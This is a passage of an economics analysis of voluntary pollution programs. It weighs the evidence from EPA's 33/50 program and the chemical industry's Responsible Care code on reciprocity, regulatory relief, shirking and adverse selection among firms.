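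Some qualitative research deals with membership directly. Sharkey and Bromley cite a 2002 study by Kollman and Prakash of companies in Britain, Germany and the United States that sought certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Industry associations and regional chambers of commerce influenced the companies' decisions, but as with the metal finishers' trade association, the influence may have come from recruitment rather than from the example of other members.

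Sharkey and Bromley also cite Bansal and Roth (2000), who found that companies trying to become greener mostly imitated their peers. But Bansal and Roth noted that firms operating close together usually faced the same regulations and social norms, so even firms that describe themselves as imitators may partly be responding to shared pressure.

### What happens when a rival defects

Reciprocity and the fear of falling behind both lead a firm to do more when its rival does more. Researchers can tell these motives apart when the rival stops. A reciprocating firm cuts back because it doesn't want to carry a burden that others have dropped. A firm that was afraid of losing customers has less to fear once its rival gives up, and may now win customers by carrying on.

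Suppose two firms compete, and a cleaner process would cost each of them 3 a year. If only one firm adopts it, that firm gains 2 a year in sales and the other loses 5. Neither firm adopts it first, because it would spend 3 to gain 2. If shareholders force one firm to adopt it, the other follows, because it would spend 3 to avoid losing 5.

Suppose the first firm now abandons the process. The second owes the repayments either way, so it compares the running cost of 1 with the gain of 2 from being the only clean firm, and keeps using the process. A firm moved only by reciprocity would stop, even though continuing is more profitable.

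The two motives predict the same conduct if the firm can avoid the whole cost by leaving, as it could if the cost were an annual membership fee of 3. The second firm would then pay 3 to gain 2 by staying, so it would leave too. A wave of departures is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity when membership is easy to drop, and stronger evidence when members abandon investments that still benefit them.

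The narrow votes cannot show how firms respond when a competitor does less than before, because a failed proposal leaves a company where it was. Asgharian and colleagues compared competitors that improved with competitors that got worse. A firm's carbon intensity fell by about 4.2 tons for each 100-ton fall in a competitor's, and rose by about 2.3 tons for each 100-ton rise. Both effects were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not.

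The second figure looks more like reciprocity, since a firm that only feared falling behind would have no reason to become dirtier because its competitor had. But Asgharian and colleagues suggest that production needs or cost-cutting may explain it. Carbon intensity also rises whenever revenue falls faster than emissions. If the price of one grade of steel drops, two steelmakers that sell it will both appear to get dirtier even if neither changes its conduct. Subtracting the average for a broader industry may not fully correct for this.

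*Social Networks and Corporate Environmental Policy* (2024) covers 1,400 large, medium-sized and small listed US companies between 2009 and 2019. It counts two companies as linked if their directors had served on boards, worked, studied or belonged to clubs together. Linked companies had more similar environmental ratings. Their ratings drifted apart more after the death of a director who connected them than after the death of an unconnected director, which suggests that the personal ties themselves had some influence.

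A firm's own environmental rating tended to get worse after minor bad news about a linked company's environmental conduct, and to improve after severe bad news. Data on environmental penalties gave similar results. If firms were simply reciprocating, they should have cut back their environmental efforts most after the worst misconduct. The pattern fits better with directors learning from their contacts what a company can get away with. Reciprocity could still play some part, because seeing an offender punished may reassure a firm that others will have to do their share.

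## The 33/50 program: toxic releases and regulatory relief

EPA's 33/50 program is unusually useful for testing the regulatory relief account because researchers can match its membership with government records of inspections, enforcement and toxic releases. The agency launched it in February 1991 as its first formal attempt to persuade companies to cut pollution voluntarily. The program covered 17 of the roughly 320 chemicals then on the Toxics Release Inventory, including benzene, mercury, lead and several solvents. It aimed to reduce national releases of these chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

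EPA first invited the 509 companies that released the most, then another 4,534 in July 1991, according to Innes and Sam (2008) in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. By 1995 EPA had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had joined. These members accounted for 58.8% of the releases in 1990. Each member filed a plan for reducing its releases, and more than 82% set specific targets. EPA could not enforce the targets, and members could leave without penalty.

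In return, members received technical advice, certificates and a mention in EPA's annual reports on the program. EPA called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning members would get no relief from normal enforcement and nonmembers would get no special scrutiny.

### Who joined

Arora and Cason (1994), writing in the magazine *Resources*, studied more than 7,000 companies invited to join the program, about 1,100 of which had done so. Large companies and those that released more of the targeted chemicals were more likely to join. At one point, as many as 60% of the companies EPA approached first had joined, compared with less than 15% of those it approached later. EPA staff had consulted the first group extensively, and Arora and Cason think this contact was an important reason for joining. Rivals that joined together may therefore have been responding to the same recruitment campaign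 rather than to each other.

Companies with many small competitors also joined more often, which Arora and Cason took as a sign that these companies compete on environmental reputation. Their sample was small, and Innes and Sam later found no significant effect of market concentration.

Arora and Cason also looked for signs of leniency towards 33/50 members. In 1993 EPA fined 23 companies under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the eight that were members received the highest fines. Membership did not bring immunity, but members were mostly large polluters, which tend to attract larger fines anyway. Companies could also count their 33/50 cuts towards a separate federal program that offered extra time to comply with parts of the Clean Air Act. That program was stricter than 33/50, and its commitments were enforceable.

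Videras and Alberini (2000), in *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, examined 218 manufacturers in the Standard & Poor's 500 index, 56% of which took part in 33/50. Companies were more likely to take part if regulators had named them as potentially responsible for more contaminated sites under Superfund, the federal cleanup law, or had more often required them to correct problems with hazardous waste.

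The same companies could join two other EPA programs that dealt with less strictly regulated pollution. Green Lights promoted efficient lighting, and WasteWi$e aimed to reduce packaging and office waste. Clean Air Act fines had no clear effect on whether a company joined Green Lights, and companies with more Superfund sites were slightly less likely to join WasteWi$e. Videras and Alberini conclude that a poor record attracts firms only to programs that deal with their own regulated pollution, as the relief account predicts. However, companies with more Superfund sites were slightly more likely to join Green Lights, which does not fit this pattern. Companies with poor records may also have joined 33/50 because they had more toxic waste to reduce.

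### Inspections before and after joining

Innes and Sam tested the relief account more directly. Their main sample was 319 publicly traded manufacturers with 1,257 facilities, which they followed from 1989 to 1995. They estimated four equations to explain:

- whether a firm joined in 1991;
- how much it released each year;
- how often state and federal officials inspected its facilities under the Clean Air Act;
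- how often officials took enforcement action, which could be anything from a notice of violation to a lawsuit.

If firms join to get regulatory relief, those under the closest scrutiny should be the most likely to join, and officials should then scrutinize them less. In 1989 and 1990, officials inspected the average member 13.5 times and the average non-member 2.6 times. Much of this gap reflects size, since members had about seven times as many employees. But after adjusting for employment, releases and other traits, Innes and Sam found that a firm was 12 percentage points more likely to join if it had faced enforcement action in those two years. Firms with more inspections and more Superfund sites were also more likely to join.

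What happened next is less clear from the raw figures.

| Share of facilities in an average year | Members, 1989–91 | Members, 1992–95 | Non-members, 1989–91 | Non-members, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected at least once | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Subject to enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

The share of facilities inspected fell slightly among members and rose among non-members. Enforcement actions became more common in both groups, but the increase was smaller among members. The difference between the groups' trends was statistically significant for inspections but not for enforcement. The average number of inspections per facility rose by about the same amount in both groups, so officials apparently visited fewer of the members' facilities but returned more often to some of them.

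After adjusting for size, releases, past violations and local conditions, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced a facility's chance of inspection by 26% and its chance of enforcement action by 44%. Because the estimates hold releases constant, these reductions are not simply the result of officials paying less attention to plants that had become cleaner.

The results suggest that joining the program affected enforcement in practice, whatever EPA intended. This could have happened without any promise of leniency. State agencies do most of the enforcement, and inspectors with limited time may have passed over companies that had already submitted a plan.

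Some of the fall in inspections might have happened without the program. Firms that officials had inspected unusually often in 1989 and 1990 were more likely to join, and unusually high rates tend to fall back on their own. Members may also have complied better with the law in ways that releases do not capture. Innes and Sam tested whether unmeasured traits affected both joining and later scrutiny and found no evidence that they did. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) cites two other studies that found fewer inspections of participants.

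It is harder to show that firms expected relief when they joined. Innes and Sam had no data on managers' expectations, so they inferred them from the fact that firms with more to gain were more likely to join.

They also examined the threat of consumer boycotts, counting a firm as exposed if its industry made a product on a 1992–93 list of boycotts, though campaigners had not targeted any firm in the sample. Exposed firms seemed more likely to join, but the result was only marginally significant in the most detailed version of the analysis and not significant in a simpler one. Firms in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a conservation group, also joined more often, which is consistent with firms joining to preempt regulation. Firms that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join, so there is little sign that members were trying to win environmentally minded customers.

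### Whether joining reduced releases

Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 52%, while releases of other chemicals on the register fell by 25%. Members cut their releases of the targeted chemicals by 59%, and non-members cut theirs by 43%. EPA regarded the program as a success, but economists disagree about how much of the reduction it caused.

Part of the reduction happened too early for the program to have caused it. EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the launch. Arora and Cason found that releases and transfers of the targeted chemicals fell by 16% between 1988 and 1990, and by another 21% between 1990 and 1991. Together these cuts come to about 34%, so industry met the 1992 target in the year the program began.

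Arora and Cason nevertheless thought the program had an effect, because the pattern changed after 1990. Releases of other chemicals had been falling faster than those of the targeted ones, by 24% between 1988 and 1990, but they fell by only 8% in the following year. However, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act also required EPA to limit toxic air emissions from industrial plants, as Fraas and Egorenkov (2018) describe in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*. About 70% of the program's target releases went into the air, so companies had reason to start cutting whether or not they joined.

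Between 1988 and 1990, members in Innes and Sam's sample had cut their releases by 18.5% and non-members by 35.5%, which is evidence against critics' suspicion that companies joined to take credit for cuts they had already made. Zhang and Khanna, who measured earlier cuts in pounds, found that plants were more likely to join if their parent companies had cut more. Both findings can be true because a large company can cut more pounds than a small one while making a smaller percentage cut.

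The law was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, because they damage the ozone layer. They made up less than 15% of the targeted releases in 1988, but without them the fall in releases between 1990 and 1996 is about 45% instead of 52%. The phase-out biases a comparison of members with non-members only if one group relied more heavily on these two chemicals.

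Economists have also disagreed about what counts as participation. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, and Innes and Sam compared member companies with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, studied individual plants but had to assume that every plant of a member company took part. Two later studies had records of which plants had made commitments: Vidovic and Khanna (2011), *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, and Bi and Khanna (2012), *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*.

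| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Estimated effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Member companies | Non-member companies | Reduction of less than 19% |
| Gamper-Rabindran | All plants of member companies | Plants of non-member companies | No reduction |
| Innes and Sam | Member companies | Non-member companies | Reduction of over 45%, mostly in 1992 |
| Vidovic and Khanna | Plants that made commitments | Other plants of member companies | No reduction |
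| Bi and Khanna | Plants that made commitments | All other plants | Significantly faster reduction |

Innes and Sam report that Vidovic and Khanna (2007) found that the effect on member companies disappeared after they adjusted for changes common to all companies in each year. Innes and Sam still found a large effect after making the same adjustment, but their estimate is probably too high because they measured releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, and the average member released almost eight times as much as the average non-member in 1990.

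If every company had halved its releases, the average member's would have fallen by 0.45 million weighted pounds and the average non-member's by 0.06 million. The difference of 0.39 million pounds, or 43% of members' initial releases, would look like an effect of the program even if the program had done nothing. The regression's adjustments for company size may remove some of this error. The gap in Innes and Sam's data was much smaller in percentage terms. Between 1991 and 1995, members cut their releases by 50% on average and non-members by 34%.

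Company-level data can also understate the program's effect, because EPA recognized a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Suppose a company has two plants with equal releases, and only the participating plant cuts its releases, by 20%. The company's total falls by 10%, and a researcher who treats both plants as participants also finds an average cut of 10%, half the true figure. Consistent with this, Bi and Khanna found a smaller effect when they used companies' membership instead of plants' own commitments.

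The arrangement also let plants free ride within a company, because a plant's managers could leave the cuts to another plant and still share in any good publicity. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 member companies and found that plants that had made commitments reduced their releases no more than those that had not.

This comparison removes any advantage that all plants of a member company shared, but it would also miss cuts that a company made across all its plants to keep its promise. Bi and Khanna's wider comparison group includes plants of companies that never joined, which such a promise would not affect. But company-wide cuts cannot fully explain the disagreement. If they were common, Bi and Khanna should have found a stronger effect when they used companies' membership, but they found a weaker one.

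Non-members may also have benefited from the program. Arora and Cason suggested that safer substitute chemicals became easier for everyone to obtain. *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* (Zhou, Bi and Segerson, 2020) shows that ignoring such benefits can make the program look much less effective than it was, because the companies in the comparison group were also improving. The evidence makes a moderate reduction plausible, but the estimates depend too much on the comparison group to give a reliable figure.

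### Members that polluted more

Zhang and Khanna suggest that the studies disagree partly because joining affected large and small polluters differently. In their model, a plant pollutes until the cost of emitting another pound equals the cost of preventing it. Emitting is costly because it attracts inspectors and public criticism. Joining changes the cost of the next pound by

*s(e) − r(e)*

where *e* is the plant's emissions, *r* is the relief it gets from regulators and the public compared with a non-member, and *s* is the additional cost of the scrutiny that comes with having made a public promise. Scrutiny becomes more costly as emissions rise, because campaigners are more likely to accuse a dirty member of hypocrisy.

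Suppose regulatory relief is worth 10 cents a pound to a plant that joins, and public scrutiny costs it 1 cent a pound for every 10,000 pounds it emits. At 40,000 pounds, scrutiny costs 4 cents a pound, so joining lowers the cost of emitting another pound by 6 cents, and the plant pollutes more than it would outside the program. At 200,000 pounds, scrutiny costs 20 cents a pound, so joining raises the cost of emitting another pound by 10 cents, and the plant cuts back. Relief and scrutiny balance at 100,000 pounds, and closer scrutiny would lower that threshold.

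Zhang and Khanna call members below the threshold free riders. These plants are also shirking, because they pollute more as members than they would have outside the program.

To test the model, Zhang and Khanna used data on 8,670 plants from 1991 to 1996. They estimated the threshold by finding the emissions level at which plants' decisions about joining changed most clearly. In their preferred sample, which includes only plants that joined in 1991 or never joined, the threshold was about 81,000 pounds a year. Members below it emitted 113% more than they would have as non-members, and members above it emitted 55% less.

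The evidence of free riding is fragile, however. When Zhang and Khanna included plants that joined after 1991, members below the threshold emitted 17% less than expected, and those above it emitted 62% less. The size of the estimated increase for small polluters is also hard to believe. The estimate compares plants that had the same emissions the year before, so if it held every year, a small member's emissions would be more than four times the expected level after two years.

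Zhang and Khanna also did not measure scrutiny. EPA's annual reports gave some members publicity, but Innes and Sam found little evidence that the wider public noticed, and they noted that even researchers had to work to get members' names. The finding that large polluters improved most is more secure than the explanation for it, because large plants may instead have cut more because they had cheaper options or closer contact with EPA.

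### After the program ended

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) follows about 12,000 plants until 2013, though EPA closed the program in 1995. It examines how plants handled their waste rather than how much they released. A plant can prevent waste at its source, as the manufacturer Eaton did by replacing the toxic solvents it used to clean metal parts. Plants can also recycle a chemical, burn it for energy or treat it to make it less harmful. EPA prefers prevention and ranks treatment last among these options.

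During the program, membership made a plant 9 percentage points more likely to take new steps to prevent waste from the targeted chemicals and 35 points more likely to treat such waste. Between 1996 and 2004, members' plants were 5 points less likely than others to take new preventive steps but still 31 points more likely to treat their waste. Between 2005 and 2013, they were 24 points more likely to treat it.

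McGuire and colleagues interpret the continued treatment as a lasting effect of the program. But they had no data on these practices from before 1991, so members may already have been treating more waste than nonmembers. This is more likely because membership also appeared to raise the probability of treating chemicals outside the program by 31 percentage points while the program ran, almost as much as for the targeted chemicals. McGuire and colleagues suggest that members applied skills learned in the program to other chemicals, but plants of large companies may have had more treatment equipment all along.

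We also learn little about reciprocity from the end of the program. It released all members from their commitments at once, so we cannot observe how a firm would react to a rival's departure. Plants that had already paid for treatment equipment might keep using it even if their owners no longer cared what rivals did. New EPA air rules also took effect from 1995 onwards, and some plants may have needed the equipment to comply.

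### Responding to rivals

Neither Innes and Sam nor Videras and Alberini included rivals' participation among their explanations for joining. Research on spillovers comes closest to measuring a response to rivals. In one version of their analysis, Zhang and Khanna followed Zhou and colleagues by including the share of an industry's plants that had joined by the previous year. In 1992, each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 4% lower releases at plants that had not joined and had no participating sibling plant in the industry.

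Reciprocity could explain this result, since firms would cut more where more of their rivals had promised to. But Zhang and Khanna interpret it as the spread of cleaner technology, and a plant would adopt a cheap new solvent even if it had no wish to reciprocate. The measure also counts how many plants joined, not how much they cut. The analysis allows each industry its own steady trend, but a sudden rule change in one industry could still have led some of its plants to join and others to cut releases without joining.

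Regulatory relief could itself make firms respond to their rivals' decisions. Suppose an agency can make 30 inspections a year among 100 plants and inspects each non-member twice as often as each member. The first plant to join lowers its chance of inspection from 30% to about 15%. Once 50 plants have joined, members face a 20% chance and non-members 40%. With 90 members, the chances are about 27% and 55%. The advantage of membership grows from 15 percentage points to 27, so each new member gives the remaining plants a stronger reason to join. A researcher would find a real peer effect on joining even if no firm cared about fairness.

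The evidence from the program therefore best supports the regulatory relief account. Firms with more enforcement trouble were more likely to join, and officials later appear to have inspected participants less often. Some plants probably shirked, but the evidence for this depends heavily on the sample and the comparison group. None of these studies tests reciprocity, because they don't separate firms' responses to rivals' effort from the effects of cheaper technology or a shift in inspections.

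EPA's invitations could provide a better test. The agency chose the first group of companies by the volume of their releases and recruited them much more actively than the rest. Researchers could compare the competitors of companies whose releases were just large enough for that group with the competitors of companies whose releases were just too small. If the first set of competitors later cut their releases more, at plants where inspections had not changed, that would be evidence that firms respond to their rivals, though researchers would still have to rule out the spread of technology as the cause.

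## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's own code

Chemical companies set up Responsible Care themselves to protect their shared reputation. This makes it a more natural place to look for reciprocity than the 33/50 program, which EPA designed and recruited firms to join.

### From Bhopal to the six codes

The program began in Canada. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey of public opinion that Dow Canada ran around its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometers had their own view of Dow, but people farther away judged it by the industry as a whole. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, and a dozen members signed it in 1983. Other companies hesitated, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat the statement as the standard of care after an accident. In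 1984 a poll showing wide public distrust and the Bhopal disaster persuaded the association to make signing a condition of membership. It later added detailed codes of practice.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which became the American Chemistry Council in 2000, adopted its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, and all of them had to take part. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

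Members accepted ten guiding principles, which included giving priority to safety and the environment when planning new products, reporting hazards promptly and helping other producers do the same. Six codes turned these principles into more than 100 management practices. They dealt with:

- community relations and emergency response;
- pollution prevention;
- process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks;
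- employee health and safety;
- distribution;
- product stewardship, meaning care for how suppliers and customers handle chemicals.

The codes required activities but set no targets for results. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste and releases, preferably at the source, without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

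### How the association policed its members

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. At first, companies had no deadline for carrying out the codes, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. Unlike in nuclear power, no outside body had to check the reports. The association relied on its many meetings, where leading companies could identify those that had fallen behind and press them to improve.

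The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the program, but it never expelled one. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose.

The association put more pressure on its members in the late 1990s. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving a committee of its members the names of lagging companies. Some companies reportedly resigned when the association urged them to do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and send the ranking to every member.

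Companies could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team checked, for instance, whether a company had a plan for chemical spills in transit, but not whether the plan worked.

### Who joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They combined the Toxics Release Inventory with business records of how many people each facility employed. Only 130 of the firms were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the facilities.

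A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They divided the pounds released of each chemical by the smallest accidental spill that requires an emergency response under federal law. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

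They then asked whether a facility was dirtier than others of its size and type:

*relative emissions = E − (a + b₁s + b₂s²)*

Here *E* is the facility's weighted emissions and *s* is its size. The terms in brackets give the emissions expected of a facility that size, estimated separately for each branch of the industry in each year. King and Lenox put the differences on a common scale and averaged them across each firm's facilities. A positive score means a firm is dirtier than expected.

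Firms with higher relative emissions in 1990 were more likely to be members, and so were firms in dirtier branches of the industry (probit coefficients of 0.237 and 0.448, respectively). A firm with a 5% chance of being a member would have about a 7% chance if its relative emissions were one standard deviation higher, or about a 13% chance if it worked in branches that were one standard deviation dirtier.

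This looks like adverse selection, since poor performers may want membership as cover, but they could also join because they have the most to learn from cleaner firms. King and Lenox add that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, or produced more per employee, and either would make them look dirtier than they were.

Larger, better-known and more specialized chemical firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, also joined more often.

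### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox measured both relative improvement, which is the yearly fall in a firm's relative emissions score, and absolute improvement, which is the yearly percentage fall in its weighted emissions. The table shows the estimated effect of membership on each. A negative number means that members improved more slowly.

| Measure and method | Firms | Facilities |
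|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement, 1990–96, members compared with similar non-members | −0.045 (significant) | −0.021 (significant) |
| Relative improvement, 1990–96, with fixed effects | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Change in absolute improvement after 1990, members compared with similar non-members | −0.091 (significant) | −0.074 (significant) |
| Change in absolute improvement after 1990, with fixed effects | −0.108 (significant) | −0.086 (significant) |

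The figure of −0.045 means a member's score improved by 0.045 less each year than a similar non-member's. If the two had the same score in 1990, the member would be about 0.2 behind after six years, allowing for the tendency of dirtier firms to catch up. That is a quarter of the standard deviation among firms, a noticeable but not dramatic difference.

Fixed effects remove any lasting difference between firms, such as an unusually dirty product. The estimate for relative improvement then depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it is imprecise. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the program did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

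The comparison with the years before 1990 is more informative, because the association's members were already known then. Until 1990, members improved at about the same rate as other firms. Afterwards, the yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. When King and Lenox used facility fixed effects, the increases were about 19 points for non-members and 11 for members, so members' facilities may also have begun improving faster, though by less than others.

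King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. Members were falling behind as the industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for firms' reasons for joining. A firm that finds pollution hard to reduce might join to get advice and still improve slowly, and in a simple comparison the program would appear to be at fault. They therefore looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join without changing anything at its Louisiana plant. They also used firms' membership in the association before the program existed and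 the share of each industry branch that had joined.

The data covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by member companies released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of reductions.

The method fails if Dow responds to the pressure in New Jersey by introducing a cleaner process at all its plants, because the Louisiana plant then changes too. The size of the effect also depends on how the data are analyzed. In an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some specifications. Their results also suggested that the program reduced pollution at a small group of plants and increased it at a much larger group. In neither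 version did they find that members reduced pollution on average, which agrees with King and Lenox.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a very different result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covers 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants.

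The smaller estimate is easier to believe. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give the rates of accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Member plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, and other plants had 1.12. The larger estimate implies that member plants would have had 4.31 without the program, nearly four times the rate at other plants.

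The statistical model also produces an impossible result. It implies that, without the program, every 100 members' plants would have had 6.70 accidents that involved process safety or breaches of safety standards related to the codes, which is more than the total of 4.31 for accidents of all kinds. Matching gives a more plausible estimate, a fall of about 30%, but it cannot adjust for differences between plants that the researchers did not measure.

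If membership did reduce accidents, the most likely reason is that safety pays for itself more often than cutting pollution does. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the property damage from a typical accident at a chemical or petrochemical plant at $26 million. By the matching estimate, membership would then save each plant about $170,000 a year on average, before counting injuries, lawsuits and insurance. A company should be willing to pay for a safety program that costs less than this even if no rival has one. In the public goods game, this is the case where *m* is above 1 and there is no dilemma.

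Preventing accidents also depends heavily on managers' attention, which the program may have increased at little cost. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and they met their counterparts regionally every quarter. Workers had their own reasons to cooperate. By contrast, cutting toxic releases usually required new equipment or a redesigned process, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might get little back for its money.

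This explanation makes the two studies compatible, but it also makes the fall in accidents weak evidence of reciprocity. Members may simply have learned from one another, or from the codes, how to avoid expensive accidents.

### Trade codes with stronger penalties

Nash counted about seven US trade associations with environmental codes, out of thousands operating nationally. The code for chemical distributors, which store chemicals and deliver them to customers, was the most strictly enforced of those she compared. The distributors' association introduced it in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline. In 1995 the association expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. In 1998 it voted to require audits at members' sites, and it later expelled nine more companies for refusing them.

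The distributors could be strict because their suppliers wanted the audits. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and each manufacturer had its own procedure. With a common audit, distributors did not have to go through a separate check for every supplier. A distributor that refused it risked losing business as well as its membership. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners.

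In the textile industry, by contrast, the association let members choose whether to adopt its code, and about a third did. The adopters tended to supply clothing brands such as The Gap and Levi's that had their own codes, so they had a reason to join that did not depend on how many other textile firms joined.

Lenox, drawing on his research with King and with Nash, blames adverse selection and shirking in trade codes on the lack of explicit penalties. The distributors' experience shows that an association can remove members that refuse an audit, but not that the remaining members polluted less. Nash called for research on that question.

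The Canadian chemical association introduced outside verification in 1994 and asked one company to leave because it had not met its commitments to the public. But its officials were reluctant to expel members that broke the law, because the association would lose influence over companies that could still damage the industry's reputation. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999. New reporting rules and government programs account for some of this fall, and there is no comparison with non-members.

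### Outside audits after 2005

The US association announced in 2002 that it would require third-party certification, in which an accredited auditing firm confirms that a company has the required management system. One reason was that government rules had come to cover most of the program's original activities. The share rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Research may also have contributed. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped improve the program.

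Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew them every three years. Auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its facilities. They checked whether the company set environmental goals and tracked its progress, but the standard set no limit on emissions.

In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification in any of several models.

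In the 2013 draft, which used a somewhat different sample, members' plants started with higher emissions. After certification, their emissions fell at about the same percentage rate as other plants', which meant a larger drop in pounds. Members appeared to do better in 2009 and 2010, perhaps because the audits needed time to work or because the recession affected the groups differently.

The draft's design could also hide one benefit of certification. Vidovic and colleagues left out plants that moved into or out of the program to keep the groups comparable. If the prospect of an audit led poor performers to resign or discouraged them from joining, certification would have reduced adverse selection without changing the conduct of the plants in the sample.

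Certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents either, according to a study of 1,136 facilities over the same period (Li, Khanna and Vidovic 2018, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). This is less surprising if members had already adopted the safety measures that saved them money.

Responsible Care has run in the United States for more than 35 years, and nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The council reports that members have cut their sulfur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017 and their greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14%. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. These figures compare members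 only with their own past, so they cannot show whether the program caused the changes.

### Whether members could see one another's effort

If chemical companies reciprocate, members should have done more than outsiders once nearly all the largest producers had committed. They apparently did no more, and perhaps less. Reciprocity could still explain this result. In the early years, members knew that their rivals had signed but received no figures on one another's progress, and a reciprocating company that suspected its rivals of doing little would have done little itself.

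Some evidence supports this reply. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized members, whose internal practices differed widely. Some merely documented what they were already doing, while at others senior managers took charge and spent heavily. But nearly all had become more involved with their neighbors, and all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals. Members thus behaved most alike in activities that outsiders could see. However, good relations with neighbors and safe deliveries also benefit the company that pays for them, so it may have had reason to act whatever its rivals did.

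The reply is also incomplete, because companies could look up one another's releases in the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox had to do a lot of work to make these figures comparable, but a chemical company's engineers would know which rival plants made similar products. Executives could also question one another at the association's meetings.

Poor visibility can explain why members did no better than outsiders, but it doesn't easily explain why they would do worse. Membership itself must have weakened their reasons to clean up. King and Lenox argue that it gave companies a kind of insurance against blame after an accident.

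Membership also brought some regulatory relief. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that federal safety officials made fewer planned inspections of members' facilities. Officials schedule these inspections in advance, so recent accidents or complaints do not explain the difference. Members' facilities were no less likely to be inspected overall, which suggests the relief was modest.

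The industry's reputation may have benefited even though members' pollution did not fall faster. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis and less after the program began. King and Lenox compare the industry with a fishing community, which has to fish less to protect its catch, whereas a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of them. If joining alone produced much of that benefit, companies had little reason to pay for cleaner plants as well.

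Shirking therefore explains the pollution results better than reciprocity does, especially if members did fall behind. If membership truly had no effect, which is consistent with the less precise estimates, members may still have been reciprocating but expected little of each other.

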